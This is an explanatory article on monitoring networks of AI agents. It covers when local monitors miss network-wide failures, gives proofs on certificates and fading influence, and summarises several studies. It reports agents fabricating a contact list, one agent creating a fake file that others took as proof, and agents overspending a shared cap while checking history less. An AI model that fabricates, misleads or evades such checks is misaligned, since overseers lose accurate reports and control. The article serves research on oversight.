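# When local monitoring of networked AI agents misses system-wide failures

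## Networks of AI agents and monitors that see only part of them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. Agents form a network when they affect one another's behaviour by exchanging messages, editing the same files or reading the same feeds. A network can cause harm that no agent in it causes alone. For example, its agents can overspend a shared budget through payments that are each within the rules, or crowd onto one server while another sits idle. Most oversight covers each agent alone or with the few others it deals with directly. This is sometimes enough to judge the whole network, but a collective failure can also pass every check.

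Few organisations yet connect AI agents to one another by design, according to industry consultations reported in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Coding tools, which start worker agents that run in parallel, are an exception, and different employees' assistants already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Much of the evidence therefore comes from simulations, with only a few incidents from real use.

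### Agents, links and the radius of a monitor

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Here the points are agents and the lines are links. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call to a software interface, or a file that both can read and write. Two linked agents are neighbours. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of links on a path from one to the other.

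Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer-service department to study failures between agents. Five service agents (support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) handle successive contacts from one customer, and each may pay compensation up to its own approval limit. A sixth agent, finance, reviews requests above the limit. Every service agent is linked to finance, and the service agents are linked to one another because each can look up what the customer has already received.

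A local monitor of radius r sees only one agent and the agents within r links of it. At radius 0 it sees a single agent's inputs and outputs, and at radius 1 it also sees the agent's neighbours. In the customer-service department, a radius-1 monitor already sees all six agents, so only a radius-0 monitor is usefully local there. In a larger network where each agent has four neighbours, a radius-2 monitor sees at most 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 agents out of perhaps ten thousand. If every agent has its own monitor, many monitors see each agent, but each monitor still checks at most 17 agents at once.

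### Why monitoring stays local

The plainest reason monitors see only part of a network is cost. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different users but share a token budget, a clinic calendar or a group order. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) Running each of 74 scenarios once, with teams of agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, meant processing about 3.4 billion tokens. Having a second model read everything the agents wrote would add to the cost of running them. Human reviewers reach their limit much sooner. Reid and colleagues warn that people faced with a fast stream of approval requests start to trust the automated output and end up approving by reflex.

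Privacy also limits what monitors can see. Records of agents' actions often contain data that a customer agreed to share with only one company, and a company that passes this data to another cannot take it back.

Each company's logs, identity systems and monitoring tools also stop at its own boundary, and by default nobody can combine them. Reid and colleagues call the result the population-scale monitoring gap, in which a company can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern across companies that they may be part of. In their hypothetical example, a few energy or insurance sellers serve a great many shopping agents. One seller cuts its price slightly, a large share of the agents switch to it together, the seller raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, though each agent has only done its job. The remedies Reid and colleagues propose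 include shared incident reporting and common instruments, but the open internet has no platform between the participants that could run them.

A company sees all of its own agents, however far apart they are in the graph, but none of their neighbours outside the company, so its view is not quite a radius-r view. If an agent deals only with outsiders, the company sees just that agent and none of its neighbours, which is a radius-0 view. The same gap can occur within a company when departments keep separate logs.

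### Failures of the whole network

A system-wide failure is a harmful state or event in the network as a whole that may not show in any single agent's behaviour. Several taxonomies classify such failures, including MAST, one by Hammond and colleagues, and one in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025). Three cases will illustrate the idea.

Too many agents can pick the same option. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see the previous round's request counts, all 16 picked A, the ten rejected agents all switched to the idle B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in every one of 12 groups. The servers together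 had room for all 16 jobs in two rounds, but the groups needed four. Given what the agents could see, it was sensible to try the larger server first and then, if it was full, the one nobody had used. When the counts were hidden, the rejected agents mostly stayed with A, so the jobs finished sooner.

Agents can exhaust a shared budget even when each payment is permitted. In Ma and colleagues' customer-service test, agents broke the $40 quarterly cap on total compensation to one customer in 47 of 60 runs. All ten language models did so at least once, although agents could make every payment within their own approval limits. Under stronger pressure to perform, they paid more and checked the payment history less often. A radius-0 monitor could enforce a rule to check that history before paying, so whether a failure is visible locally depends partly on what the local monitor checks.

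In the remaining case, all the agents adopt a false claim. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues report that in mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for the list over four days while humans kept telling them it didn't exist. A check on o3 alone could have caught the invention at the start. Catching it later would have been harder, because each agent was responding to a real file.

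### Detecting, forecasting and tracing

A monitor may detect a failure without being able to forecast it, and may do both without finding the cause. Detection means checking the present state, such as whether the total is over $40, while forecasting has to succeed while there is still time to act. In *AgentForesight* (2026), a small auditing model follows a run by stronger agents and tries to predict failure before the run ends.

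Tracing a failure to its source is hard even when the failure is already known. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), accuracy in one test setting ranged from 52% to 69% for naming the agent at fault and from 23% to 38% for naming the step. Ma and colleagues had more success with small workflows. Their auditor, a language model with access to the full record of a run, identified all 44 failures that the researchers had chosen to include in a set of 100 runs. It also filed findings on 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of these findings may be real problems of another kind. Because this auditor sees the whole network, its results don't show how well a local monitor would do.

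Reid and colleagues separate three obstacles to tracing. The log may have gaps, it may be complete but make the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many reasonable actions together. Better records don't help with the third. Suppose three agents each pay a customer $15 under the $40 cap. The last payment takes the total over the cap, but leaving out any one of the three would have kept it under. For large populations, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, add that observing a collective pattern does not show what caused it, since the platform's design, the models' similarity and the timing of their moves may all contribute. They recommend changing such conditions in a controlled way and checking whether the pattern changes too.

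### What happens to the observations

Two sets of monitors with the same radius can differ greatly in what they find, depending on how their operators use the observations. With separate verdicts, each monitor passes or fails what it observes, and nobody compares the results. With pooled counts, operators add up the monitors' numbers without knowing which agent did what and when. With joint records, operators match the full observations from all the monitors by agent, time and case.

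Each $15 payment passes when checked separately, but adding the three amounts reveals the overspend. Counting idle agents across a team can likewise reveal a problem that checking each agent separately would miss, since one idle agent may have a good reason to wait, but nine in ten being idle points to a problem with the team. When agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 shared a token budget in work by Paliskara and colleagues, the proportion that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, though the scenarios also differed between team sizes.

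Other failures leave the counts looking normal. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company with three support departments, each with its own monitoring. The technical department escalates 19% of its cases to senior specialists, compared with its usual 18%, and re-routes its usual 10%. Account management sends 24% of its cases for a manager's approval, compared with its usual 25%, and re-routes its usual 7%. These rates would not cause concern, either separately or combined. But some customers are sent from general support to technical, then to account management, and then back to technical, so their problems are handled five times instead of the normal one or two. To find this loop, someone has to follow the same case through all three departments' logs.

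A monitor with a narrow view can sometimes catch failures that show up only when agents' logs are compared. When the agents of Paliskara and colleagues placed group orders, one user's special request had been sent to the ordering agent before the order in 94–99% of runs, but it was in the text that agent was working from in only 47–67%. The sender's log shows that the message was sent in time, and the ordering agent's log may show an order consistent with everything it had read. Comparing the two logs reveals that the request was sent but missing from the text the ordering agent used. Since the two agents are neighbours, a radius-1 monitor could make this comparison.

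Privacy rules affect these uses differently. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. Readers can therefore conclude little from a statement that local monitoring missed a failure unless they know whether the monitors' operators were allowed to add up or match what they had seen.

### A network with two options

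Real deployments are too complex to reason about exactly, so it helps to consider a much simpler network. It has N agents, and each holds one of two options, A or B. These might be two servers, two sellers, or "the list exists" and "the list does not exist". At each step, a randomly chosen agent looks at its neighbours' current choices and then states whether it now chooses A or B. The set-up comes from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), where all agents run on the same language model and each sees the opinions of all the others. In the general version, an agent sees only its neighbours.

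One number summarises the state of the whole network:

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N}$$

Here $N_A$ agents hold A and the other $N_B$ hold B. Even division gives m = 0, and unanimity gives m = 1 or m = −1. If 12 of 16 agents hold A, m is 0.5. Physicists call a summary of this kind an order parameter; the share of agents on A, which equals (1 + m)/2, would serve equally well.

An agent's bias is its leaning when its neighbours are evenly split, and its coupling is how strongly it follows them. A standard formula puts the two together. When agent i revises, it picks A with probability

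$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(h + J m_i)}}$$

where h is the bias, J is the coupling, and $m_i$ is the same measure as m but taken over agent i's neighbours only. With h and J both zero, the agent tosses a fair coin. With h = 0 and J = 1, an agent whose neighbours all hold A picks A about 88% of the time. Language models need not follow this curve exactly, but experimenters can measure the curve they do follow, by showing an agent different majorities and counting its answers.

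A probability distribution lists every possible outcome with its probability. Sixteen agents with two options each have 65,536 possible outcomes. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as agent 1 picking A given that agent 2 has picked A. Correlation measures how much more often two agents' choices match than they would if each agent chose independently at its usual rates.

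Correlation between agents' choices can matter even when the individual agents haven't changed, as Ezaki and colleagues showed with their two servers. They gave each agent a number without saying what to do with it. In some groups all the agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had different numbers, they spread their simultaneous requests over both servers and more jobs got done, but the overall frequency of each choice barely changed. Someone who knew only how often agents chose server A would have seen almost no difference between the groups that did well and those that did badly.

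The questions for any network of agents are therefore which system-wide failures monitors of a given radius can rule out, which can go undetected by every monitor, and how the way agents influence one another determines this.

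## What a complete set of local views can and cannot establish

Even if every agent in a network has its own radius-r monitor and every monitor works perfectly, there are limits to what the monitors can establish, however the agents influence one another. Computer scientists worked out these limits for networks of computers that have to notice their own faults. *Introduction to local certification* (Feuilloley, 2019) surveys this field. The usual standard for separate verdicts is that every monitor must pass a network that is in order, and at least one must raise an alarm when something is wrong.

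### Rules that neighbours can check

A complete set of radius-r monitors can verify any rule that only requires each neighbourhood of radius r to look right. One example is the rule that no two neighbouring agents may hold the same lock, a marker that gives its holder the sole right to change something, such as a file. Each radius-1 monitor compares its agent's lock with those of the agent's neighbours, so if two neighbours hold the same lock, both their monitors detect it. If no monitor raises an alarm, the rule holds everywhere, however large the network is.

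If the rule is changed slightly, so that no two agents anywhere may hold the same lock, radius-1 monitors can no longer check it. Two holders ten links apart break the rule, but each monitor sees at most one of them, and one holder is allowed.

### One ring or two

Suppose that agents pass a stop notice from neighbour to neighbour, and the operators want to know whether a notice that starts at one agent will reach all the others. The notice can reach them all only if the network is connected, meaning that a path of links joins any two agents. For example, a single ring of 2n agents is connected, but a network made of two separate rings of n agents each is not.

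In a ring, a radius-r monitor sees its own agent and r agents on each side, which makes 2r + 1. When n is larger than 2r + 1, at least one agent of each ring lies outside the view, so the monitor sees a row of agents whose ends don't meet. With r = 2 and n = 6, every monitor sees a row of five, both in the ring of twelve and in the two rings of six. The operators receive twelve identical views either way, and pooled counts come out the same too. (With n = 5, the monitors in a small ring would see it close.)

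Even if every agent has a distinct name, monitors that judge separately cannot detect that two small rings are disconnected from each other. For any monitor, we can cut its ring at a link outside its view, cut the other ring anywhere, and join the loose ends to make one large ring. The monitor's view, including the names, is unchanged. It has to pass the large ring, which is connected, so it also passes the two small rings. The same argument applies to every monitor, with the cut chosen to fall outside that monitor's view, so none of them raises an alarm.

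Feuilloley gives a similar proof for rows and rings. Monitors miss a ring when the network should be a row, because every agent in the ring has the same kind of view as an agent in the middle of a long row. The reverse fault is easy to catch, because the agents at the ends of a row have only one neighbour.

Names do help an operator who has joint records. Because neighbouring agents' views overlap, the operator can match the names, trace a path from agent to agent, and see whether it returns to its start after six steps or twelve.

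### Certificates

Monitors that only give separate verdicts can do much better if each agent carries a short label, called a certificate. In a proof-labelling scheme, an issuer who knows the whole network writes the labels, and each monitor reads the labels of its own agent and that agent's neighbours. If the network has the property being checked, some set of labels must make every monitor pass, and if it lacks the property, at least one monitor must raise an alarm whatever the labels are.

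The standard example is certifying a spanning tree, a set of links that joins all the agents without forming a loop. *Local Certification of Vertex and Edge Connectivity* (Chang, Lee and Tsai, 2026) describes it as follows.

1. The issuer picks one agent as the root. Each agent's label holds the root's name, the agent's distance from the root, and the name of its parent, a neighbour one step closer to the root.
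2. Each monitor checks that its agent and all the neighbours have the same root name on their labels.
3. If an agent's distance is 0, its monitor checks that the agent really has the root's name.
4. Otherwise the monitor checks that the parent's distance is smaller by one.

This works because the distance falls with each step from an agent to its parent. A path that starts at any agent and follows the parents therefore cannot loop, and must end at an agent with distance 0. That agent must have the root's name, which only one agent has.

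This scheme alone cannot tell one ring from two, because Chang and colleagues, like most of the field, assume a connected network. If there are two rings, an issuer could name a different root in each. No link joins the rings, so no monitor would see both names, and every check would pass. The scheme does detect the split if every agent receives the root's name from one common announcement, because only one ring contains that root. In the other ring, an agent with the smallest distance either has distance 0 but does not have the root's name, or has no neighbour with a smaller distance. In either case, its monitor raises an alarm.

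Feuilloley and Hirvonen (2018), in *Local verification of global proofs*, study labels that all agents share. They imagine an outside operator who sees the whole network and occasionally broadcasts something short, such as the name of a leader. One name is also enough to check the stricter lock rule. The operator announces who holds the lock, and a monitor raises an alarm if its agent holds the lock but has a different name. Two holders can't both have the announced name, so even radius-0 monitors catch the violation.

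Once monitors have a certified tree, they can also check totals. Feuilloley describes labels that count the marked agents in each branch, and labels can add up payments in the same way. Suppose the three agents whose $15 payments together broke the $40 cap form a chain with the root at one end. Each label holds the agent's own payment plus the total on the label below it, which gives $15, $30 and $45. The root's monitor sees $45 and raises an alarm. If the issuer had written a smaller figure, the addition would be wrong at some agent. The agents must update the labels after every payment, because a certificate only covers the payments made before it was written.

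### What certificates cost and who must be trusted

The main cost is the length of the labels, which depends heavily on the property. These are some of the bounds that Feuilloley lists.

| Property of a network of n agents | Bits per agent, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Neighbours hold different locks | none |
| Marked links form a spanning tree | log n |
| No two agents are more than k links apart | between n/k and n log n |
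| Some reshuffling of the agents leaves the network unchanged | n² |
| Any property whatever | at most n² |

In a network of 10,000 agents, a name takes 14 bits, so a label with two names and a distance takes about 42 bits. A label of n² bits, where n is the number of agents, contains a map of the whole network and would be 100 million bits long here. Each monitor then has the full map and only checks that it is correct around its own agent.

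The shape of the network also affects how many bits it takes to certify a limit on distance. It takes many in general, but *A Note on Diameter Certification in Trees* (2026) gives a scheme for trees that needs at most 3⌈log₂(d + 1)⌉ bits for a limit of d links, which is 15 bits for d = 20.

Labels much shorter than log n fail for a reason similar to the one in the ring example. Suppose the issuer wants to certify that the network is a row, and monitors see their neighbours' labels but not their names. With so few possible labels, a long enough row contains two links, a–b and further along c–d, where a has the same label as c, and b the same as d. Cutting both links and joining c to b turns the stretch from b to c into a ring. Each agent in it has the same labels beside it as before, so every monitor still passes.

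Chang and colleagues use a more elaborate argument of this kind for networks that should stay connected when links break. If no agent has more than a fixed number of links, labels of constant length can certify that the network stays connected after losing any one link. Certifying that it stays connected after losing any two requires label length to grow with log n.

Operators can also reduce a monitor's radius by writing on each label what the wider view would have shown, which makes the labels longer. In *Decreasing verification radius in local certification*, Feuilloley, Janoušek and colleagues (2024) show that reducing the radius by δ multiplies the label length by roughly (Δ − 1)^δ, where Δ is the largest number of links any agent has. If each agent has four neighbours, going from radius 3 to radius 1 makes the labels about nine times longer. They prove that most of this increase is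 unavoidable for some properties.

Monitors can work with shorter labels if they only have to catch networks that are badly wrong. *Testability and Local Certification of Monotone Properties in Minor-Closed Classes* (Esperet and Norin, 2022) considers monitors that need to raise an alarm only when fixing the network would require changing at least a given fraction of its links. Labels of constant length are then enough to check some properties, such as having no loops, in networks that can be drawn on paper without crossing links.

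The issuer doesn't have to be honest, because wrong labels can cause false alarms but cannot get a faulty network past every monitor. The monitors must still read the actual links and labels and apply the checks correctly. Whoever assigns names must also keep them distinct, because two agents with the same name could both pass as the root. If a label is broadcast, everyone must receive the same broadcast. Otherwise, the source could hide the split between the two rings by announcing one root to half the agents and another to the rest.

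The labels don't have to come from a central issuer with a view of the whole network, which several companies with separate logs lack. In the fault-tolerant programs for which researchers first developed certificates, the computers build the tree together and record their distances as they go. The papers above prove theorems about computer networks and don't include tests of this with language-model agents.

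Labels can also become corrupted later. *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) allows up to i wrong labels within 2i + 1 links of any agent. For three properties, including having a loop and having no loop, monitors can avoid false alarms if each looks 2i + 1 links away. Looking only i links away is not enough, however long the labels are.

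### How far apart two situations look

In the ring example the two situations produce exactly the same views. More often, a failure changes how likely each view is, and the total variation distance measures by how much. Let P(v) be the probability of view v when the network is healthy, and Q(v) its probability when the network has failed. The distance is

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

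The total variation distance between the views a monitor gets in a healthy network and in a failed one is 0 when each view is as likely in one as in the other, and 1 when no view can occur in both. Suppose a monitor sees only whether a queue is full, which happens 30% of the time in a healthy network and 50% of the time in a failed one. The probabilities of "full" and "not full" each differ by 0.2, so the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

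A detector is any rule that decides, for each view, whether to raise an alarm, possibly with some randomness. Let a(v) be the probability that it raises an alarm at view v. Let D be its detection rate, the probability of an alarm in a failed network, and F its false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm in a healthy one. The indistinguishability bound states that

$$D - F \le d(P,Q)$$

To prove it, write the difference as a sum over views:

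$$D - F = \sum_v a(v)\,\bigl(Q(v) - P(v)\bigr)$$

Each a(v) lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is largest when the detector always raises an alarm at views with Q(v) > P(v) and never at the others. D − F then equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P on those views. Since P and Q each add up to 1, Q falls short of P by the same total on the remaining views. Each total therefore equals d(P,Q), which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

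In the queue example, a detector that raises an alarm whenever the queue is full catches 50% of failures (D) and raises a false alarm in 30% of cases without a failure (F). The difference is 20 percentage points, and no other rule achieves a larger one. If the network is as likely to have failed as not, the chance of a correct judgement is ½(1 + D − F), so it cannot exceed 60%.

The bound applies to whatever the detector receives, whether that is one monitor's view or the joint record of all of them, and the distance can differ greatly between the two. Suppose that two agents each choose A or B with equal probability, independently when the network is healthy but always identically when it has failed. Each agent looks like a fair coin in both situations, so the distance for a single view is 0 however long the monitor watches. For the pair of choices, the distance is ½ after one round and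 1 − 1/1024 after ten, because independent agents match in all ten rounds with probability 1/1024. The groups that Ezaki and colleagues compared on two servers came close to this case. The distance for a single view can also be small without being zero, for instance when order across the whole network changes each local view only slightly, as in phase transitions.

### Different situations with the same views

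In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026), who works at the company Tote AI, applies this kind of reasoning to teams of AI agents and distinguishes two failures. In a same-view failure, different states of the world produce the same local views. In a non-fitting failure, the local views agree wherever they overlap, but no possible state of the world would produce them all. Mathematicians call a system of local data a sheaf when neither failure can happen, so that local pieces that agree where they overlap always come from exactly one whole.

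Identical views cause harm only when the situations that produce them call for different responses. Heng proves that an agent can always act correctly if and only if, for each thing it might observe, at least one action is right in every situation that fits the observation. If stopping to ask a human is acceptable in all of those situations, the agent can do that, though it will get less done.

When k situations look identical but each needs a different action, the agent chooses each action with the same probability in all of them. Its chances of success therefore add up to at most 1, so its chance in the worst situation is at most 1/k. Discussion among agents doesn't raise this limit, because it adds nothing to what they have already observed between them.

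Heng tested this by hiding one event in a log. In each of 40 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol read a log of 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted and re-applied changes to one shared parameter, and then had to name the version in force at the end. The last event could be any of three operations, each of which left a different version in force. One form of the task showed this event and the other hid it. When it was hidden, the prompt was identical whichever operation had occurred, so a guess would be right a third of the time.

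The model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the last event. When it could not, it solved 12 at low reasoning effort, 17 at medium and 14 at high. It solved 13 with a second agent as verifier, and 13 of 39 with a majority vote over five answers (one task was missing because of a technical error). None of these five scores is significantly better than guessing. The model again solved all 40 when it was given either one added sentence naming the current version or a tool that could look up the hidden event. With a similar tool that could not reveal the event, it solved 13.

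The scores near one third follow from the design, since nothing in the prompt depended on the answer. GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, which roughly matched its chance of being right. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 as if the hidden event had changed nothing, and all 76 answers were wrong. A monitor built on such a model could report a definite answer that its view does not support. Heng constructed the tasks, so they don't show how often real agents lack a decisive fact.

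### Views that agree but fit no situation

In a non-fitting failure, the agents may together have all the relevant facts. Suppose agents A, B and C must each run a job on Monday or Tuesday. A and B need the same day, B and C need the same day, and A and C need different days because they share a machine. Three monitors each check a different pair and confirm that it has a workable plan. Any two monitors' findings also agree about the agent they both check, because each finding leaves both days open for that agent. Yet no timetable satisfies all three rules, since the first two force A and C onto the same day.

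The monitors miss this because they compare what is possible for each pair. Once each agent commits to a day, the committed days act as certificates. Whichever days the agents choose, at least one pair breaks its rule, and the monitor for that pair detects it.

Whether pairwise checks of possibilities are enough depends on how the groups overlap. Database researchers proved in the early 1980s that such checks always suffice when the overlaps form a tree, and that they can fail on any pattern with a loop. Without the rule about A and C, the remaining rules form a chain from A to B to C. Since the pairs agree on what is possible for B, choosing Monday for A leaves a matching day for B, and then one for C. On a tree, each new agent has to fit only one earlier choice, so there is always a choice that works. With the third rule included, C has to fit both A and B, which the pairwise checks do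 not guarantee is possible.

Heng gives two examples of tree-like teams. In one, a planner hands over to a coder, which then hands over to a tester. In the other, every other member reconciles only with an orchestrator that holds all the shared information. Three teams that each share an interface with the other two form a loop.

Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose any number of agents form a ring, and neighbours must choose the same day, except for one pair that must choose different days. These rules can't all hold together, but if any one is removed, the rest can. A monitor therefore has to check every rule in the ring together to find the contradiction, and a radius-r monitor misses it whenever the ring has more than 2r + 1 agents.

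Heng planted 600 errors in test networks whose links were each labeled "same" or "opposite". Each error was one wrong label on a loop. Pairwise checks caught none of them. Checking every loop of up to three links caught 18%, up to four links caught 44%, and up to six links caught 66%. With joint records, a monitor can instead start with one agent's value, work out the others along a spanning tree, and compare the two ends of each link outside the tree, making one comparison per link. This method caught all 600 errors.

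Heng checked whether such errors arise without anyone planting them, using ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list the kinds of things in a subject. In a public competition, programs match equivalent terms in seven ontologies about academic conferences, two ontologies at a time. Heng looked for chains of "same as" links that start in one ontology, pass through others and return to a different term in the first. In several programs' results, for example, such a chain made "Author" and "Author of paper" in one ontology equivalent, although each pairwise list looked fine.

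Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained at least one collision that no pairwise check could detect. A collision is not necessarily a mistake, because the method assumes that two terms in one ontology always mean different things, but there is some evidence that many are. In the 2025 results, 42% of the matches on such chains were missing from the competition's reference answers, compared with 27% of other matches, though the reference answers are incomplete. The matching programs were not language-model agents working as a team.

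In a further experiment that did use language-model agents, Heng built 40 tasks from the competition data, each with a conflict of this kind, and had GPT-6 Sol decide which matches to keep. When one agent saw all the candidate matches, it left no conflicts. When a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies and Heng merged their results, 9 of the 40 merged networks still contained a hidden conflict. The model and the candidates were the same, so the difference came from limiting each agent's view to one pair. Because every task started with a conflict, 9 in 40 does not estimate how often such failures occur in practice, and the result comes from one model and one subject area.

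A pairwise check on the merged results never raised an alarm. A check of the whole network found all nine conflicts and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without conflicts. To repair the conflicts, the software reported each bad chain of matches to every agent with a match in it, and each agent then deleted its own match. The agents removed 47 matches, although one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough. As a result, the average accuracy score fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774.

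## When influence fades with distance and local monitoring is enough

Local monitors failed on the two rings and the three-way timetable because the decisive fact could lie anywhere in the network. In many networks, though, an agent's behaviour hardly depends on what distant agents do, so a monitor that ignores them makes only a small error. Around 1970 the Soviet mathematician Roland Dobrushin found a simple condition that guarantees this. He was studying models of magnets, in which each atom responds to its neighbours, but the mathematics also applies to agents that choose between A and B.

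### The influence matrix

To measure how much agent j influences agent i, fix what all the other agents hold and compare agent i's behaviour when j holds A with its behaviour when j holds B. With two options, the total variation distance between the two behaviours is just the change in the probability that i picks A. The influence of j on i is the largest change that any arrangement of the other agents allows:

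$$C_{ij} = \max_{\text{others}} \bigl| P(i \text{ picks A} \mid j \text{ on A}) - P(i \text{ picks A} \mid j \text{ on B}) \bigr|$$

The influence matrix is the table of all these numbers. Row i shows how much each agent can influence agent i, with a zero for every agent that is not its neighbour.

Suppose an agent has four neighbours. It picks A 50% of the time when they are evenly split between A and B, 70% when three of them hold A and 84% when all four do, and it treats B the same way. One neighbour can change the agent's probability of picking A by at most 20 percentage points, by turning a 2–2 split into 3–1. The agent's row therefore has four entries of 0.2 and adds up to 0.8.

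Dobrushin's condition is that every row of the matrix adds up to less than 1. If the largest row sum, ρ, is 0.8, no agent's probability of picking A can change by more than 80 percentage points, even if all its neighbours switch at once.

### Why the effect shrinks with every link

Suppose two copies of the network start out the same, except that agent j is stuck on A in one and on B in the other. At each step, the same agent revises its choice in both copies, using the same random number between 0 and 1. In each copy, it picks A if the number is below its probability of picking A there. The agent's two choices therefore differ only if the number falls between the two probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent i currently holds different options in the two copies.

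1. When agent i revises, the gap between its two probabilities is at most the sum of $C_{ik}$ over the neighbours k that differ, because changing those neighbours one at a time turns one copy's neighbourhood into the other's. On average, therefore, $p_i \le \sum_k C_{ik}\,p_k$.
2. No $p_k$ is larger than 1, so $p_i$ is at most ρ for every agent except j.
3. An agent two or more links from j has only neighbours that are at least one link from j. Their probabilities are at most ρ, so its own is at most ρ × ρ.
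4. Each further link adds another factor of ρ, which gives $p_i \le \rho^{\,d}$ for an agent at distance d from j.

With ρ = 0.8, forcing one agent to switch changes the behaviour of an agent ten links away by at most 11 percentage points, and that of an agent twenty links away by at most about 1 point.

By the same argument, the effect of the network's starting state fades over time. If two copies start in completely different states and no agent is stuck, the largest $p_i$ falls by a factor of ρ each time all the agents have revised. A network that meets Dobrushin's condition therefore has only one long-run pattern of behaviour, so it cannot settle into a bad collective state in some runs and a good one in others.

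A more general version allows the agents themselves to change. Rebeschini and van Handel (2015), in *Can Local Particle Filters Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, state it as Dobrushin's comparison theorem. Multiplying the influence matrix by itself n times gives the influence that travels along routes of n links, and adding up all these powers gives a matrix of total influence:

$$D = I + C + C^2 + C^3 + \dots$$

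Here I is the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If an update changes how each agent j responds to the others by at most $b_j$, agent i's long-run behaviour changes by at most $\sum_j D_{ij} b_j$. Suppose a supplier's update to the model behind one agent changes that agent's answers by up to 10 percentage points. With ρ = 0.8, the long-run behaviour of an agent twenty links away changes by less than 0.6 percentage points.

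Total influence can also fade with distance when agents directly influence others that are not their neighbours, as long as this direct influence falls off fast enough. Rebeschini and van Handel multiply each entry of the matrix by a factor that grows exponentially with the distance between the two agents. If each row still adds up to less than 1, total influence falls exponentially with distance.

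### An error bound for a monitor of radius r

Suppose that, before deployment, operators test one agent together with all the agents within r links of it, and make up the messages that arrive from outside. To see how far the result can be from the agent's behaviour in the real network, run the two copies again, but let every agent outside the radius differ. The agents at the edge of the view then differ with probability at most ρ, those one link further in with probability at most ρ², and the agent at the centre with probability at most

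$$\rho^{\,r+1}$$

If the central agent fails 3% of the time in the test, its failure rate in the network is within ρ^(r+1) of 3%, whatever the outside agents do. The bound doesn't depend on the number of outside agents, so the same radius works for a hundred agents or a million. To keep the error within one percentage point, the radius r must be at least 6 when ρ is 0.5, 20 when ρ is 0.8, and 89 when ρ is 0.95.

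A failure may involve several agents at once, for example when two neighbours must not both approve the same refund. The errors for those agents then add up, and agents nearer the edge of the view have larger errors. The bound is of little use in a network where every agent is linked to every other, because no agent is more than one link away.

### From local rates to the network-wide rate

Fading influence also lets operators predict the state of the whole network from local rates. Let $s_i$ be +1 if agent i holds A and −1 if it holds B, so that the order parameter m is the average of all the $s_i$. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, divided by N²:

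$$\mathrm{Var}(m) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = \frac{\chi}{N}$$

where χ, the susceptibility, is the sum of one agent's covariances with all the agents, itself included, averaged over the network. If each agent holds A half the time, covariance and correlation are the same thing. Independent agents then have χ = 1, because each correlates only with itself. If all the agents always move together, χ = N and the variance of m stays at 1 however large the network is. The share of agents on A is (1 + m)/2, so its variance is a quarter as large, χ/4N.

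When influence runs equally in both directions along each link, the covariance of two agents is at most their total influence $D_{ij}$. Each row of D adds up to at most 1 + ρ + ρ² + …, so

$$\chi \le \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, χ is at most 5. In a network of 10,000 agents, the standard deviation of the share of agents on A is at most 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for independent agents. So the 10,000 agents are at least as informative as 2,000 independent ones.

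The formula also works for failures, with $s_i$ replaced by 1 if agent i is failing and 0 if it isn't. If local monitors show that agents are failing 3% of the time on average, and χ is small compared with N, then close to 3% of the agents are failing at almost any moment. Pooled counts are enough to estimate this average, and operators don't need a monitor on every agent, because a few hundred monitors placed far apart give nearly independent readings.

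### What fading influence does not guarantee

Local monitoring still cannot check limits on exact totals. Suppose 10,000 agents each spend one token with probability one half, without influencing one another, and together must not spend more than 5,000. They break this limit about half the time. No local view shows whether they have, even though ρ is 0 and every agent behaves as expected.

If the cap is instead 5,200 and χ is 2, the total has a standard deviation of about 71. The cap is then nearly three standard deviations above the average, so the agents will seldom reach it. Operators who have to rely on local rates can therefore protect a shared budget by setting each agent's allowance well below its equal share.

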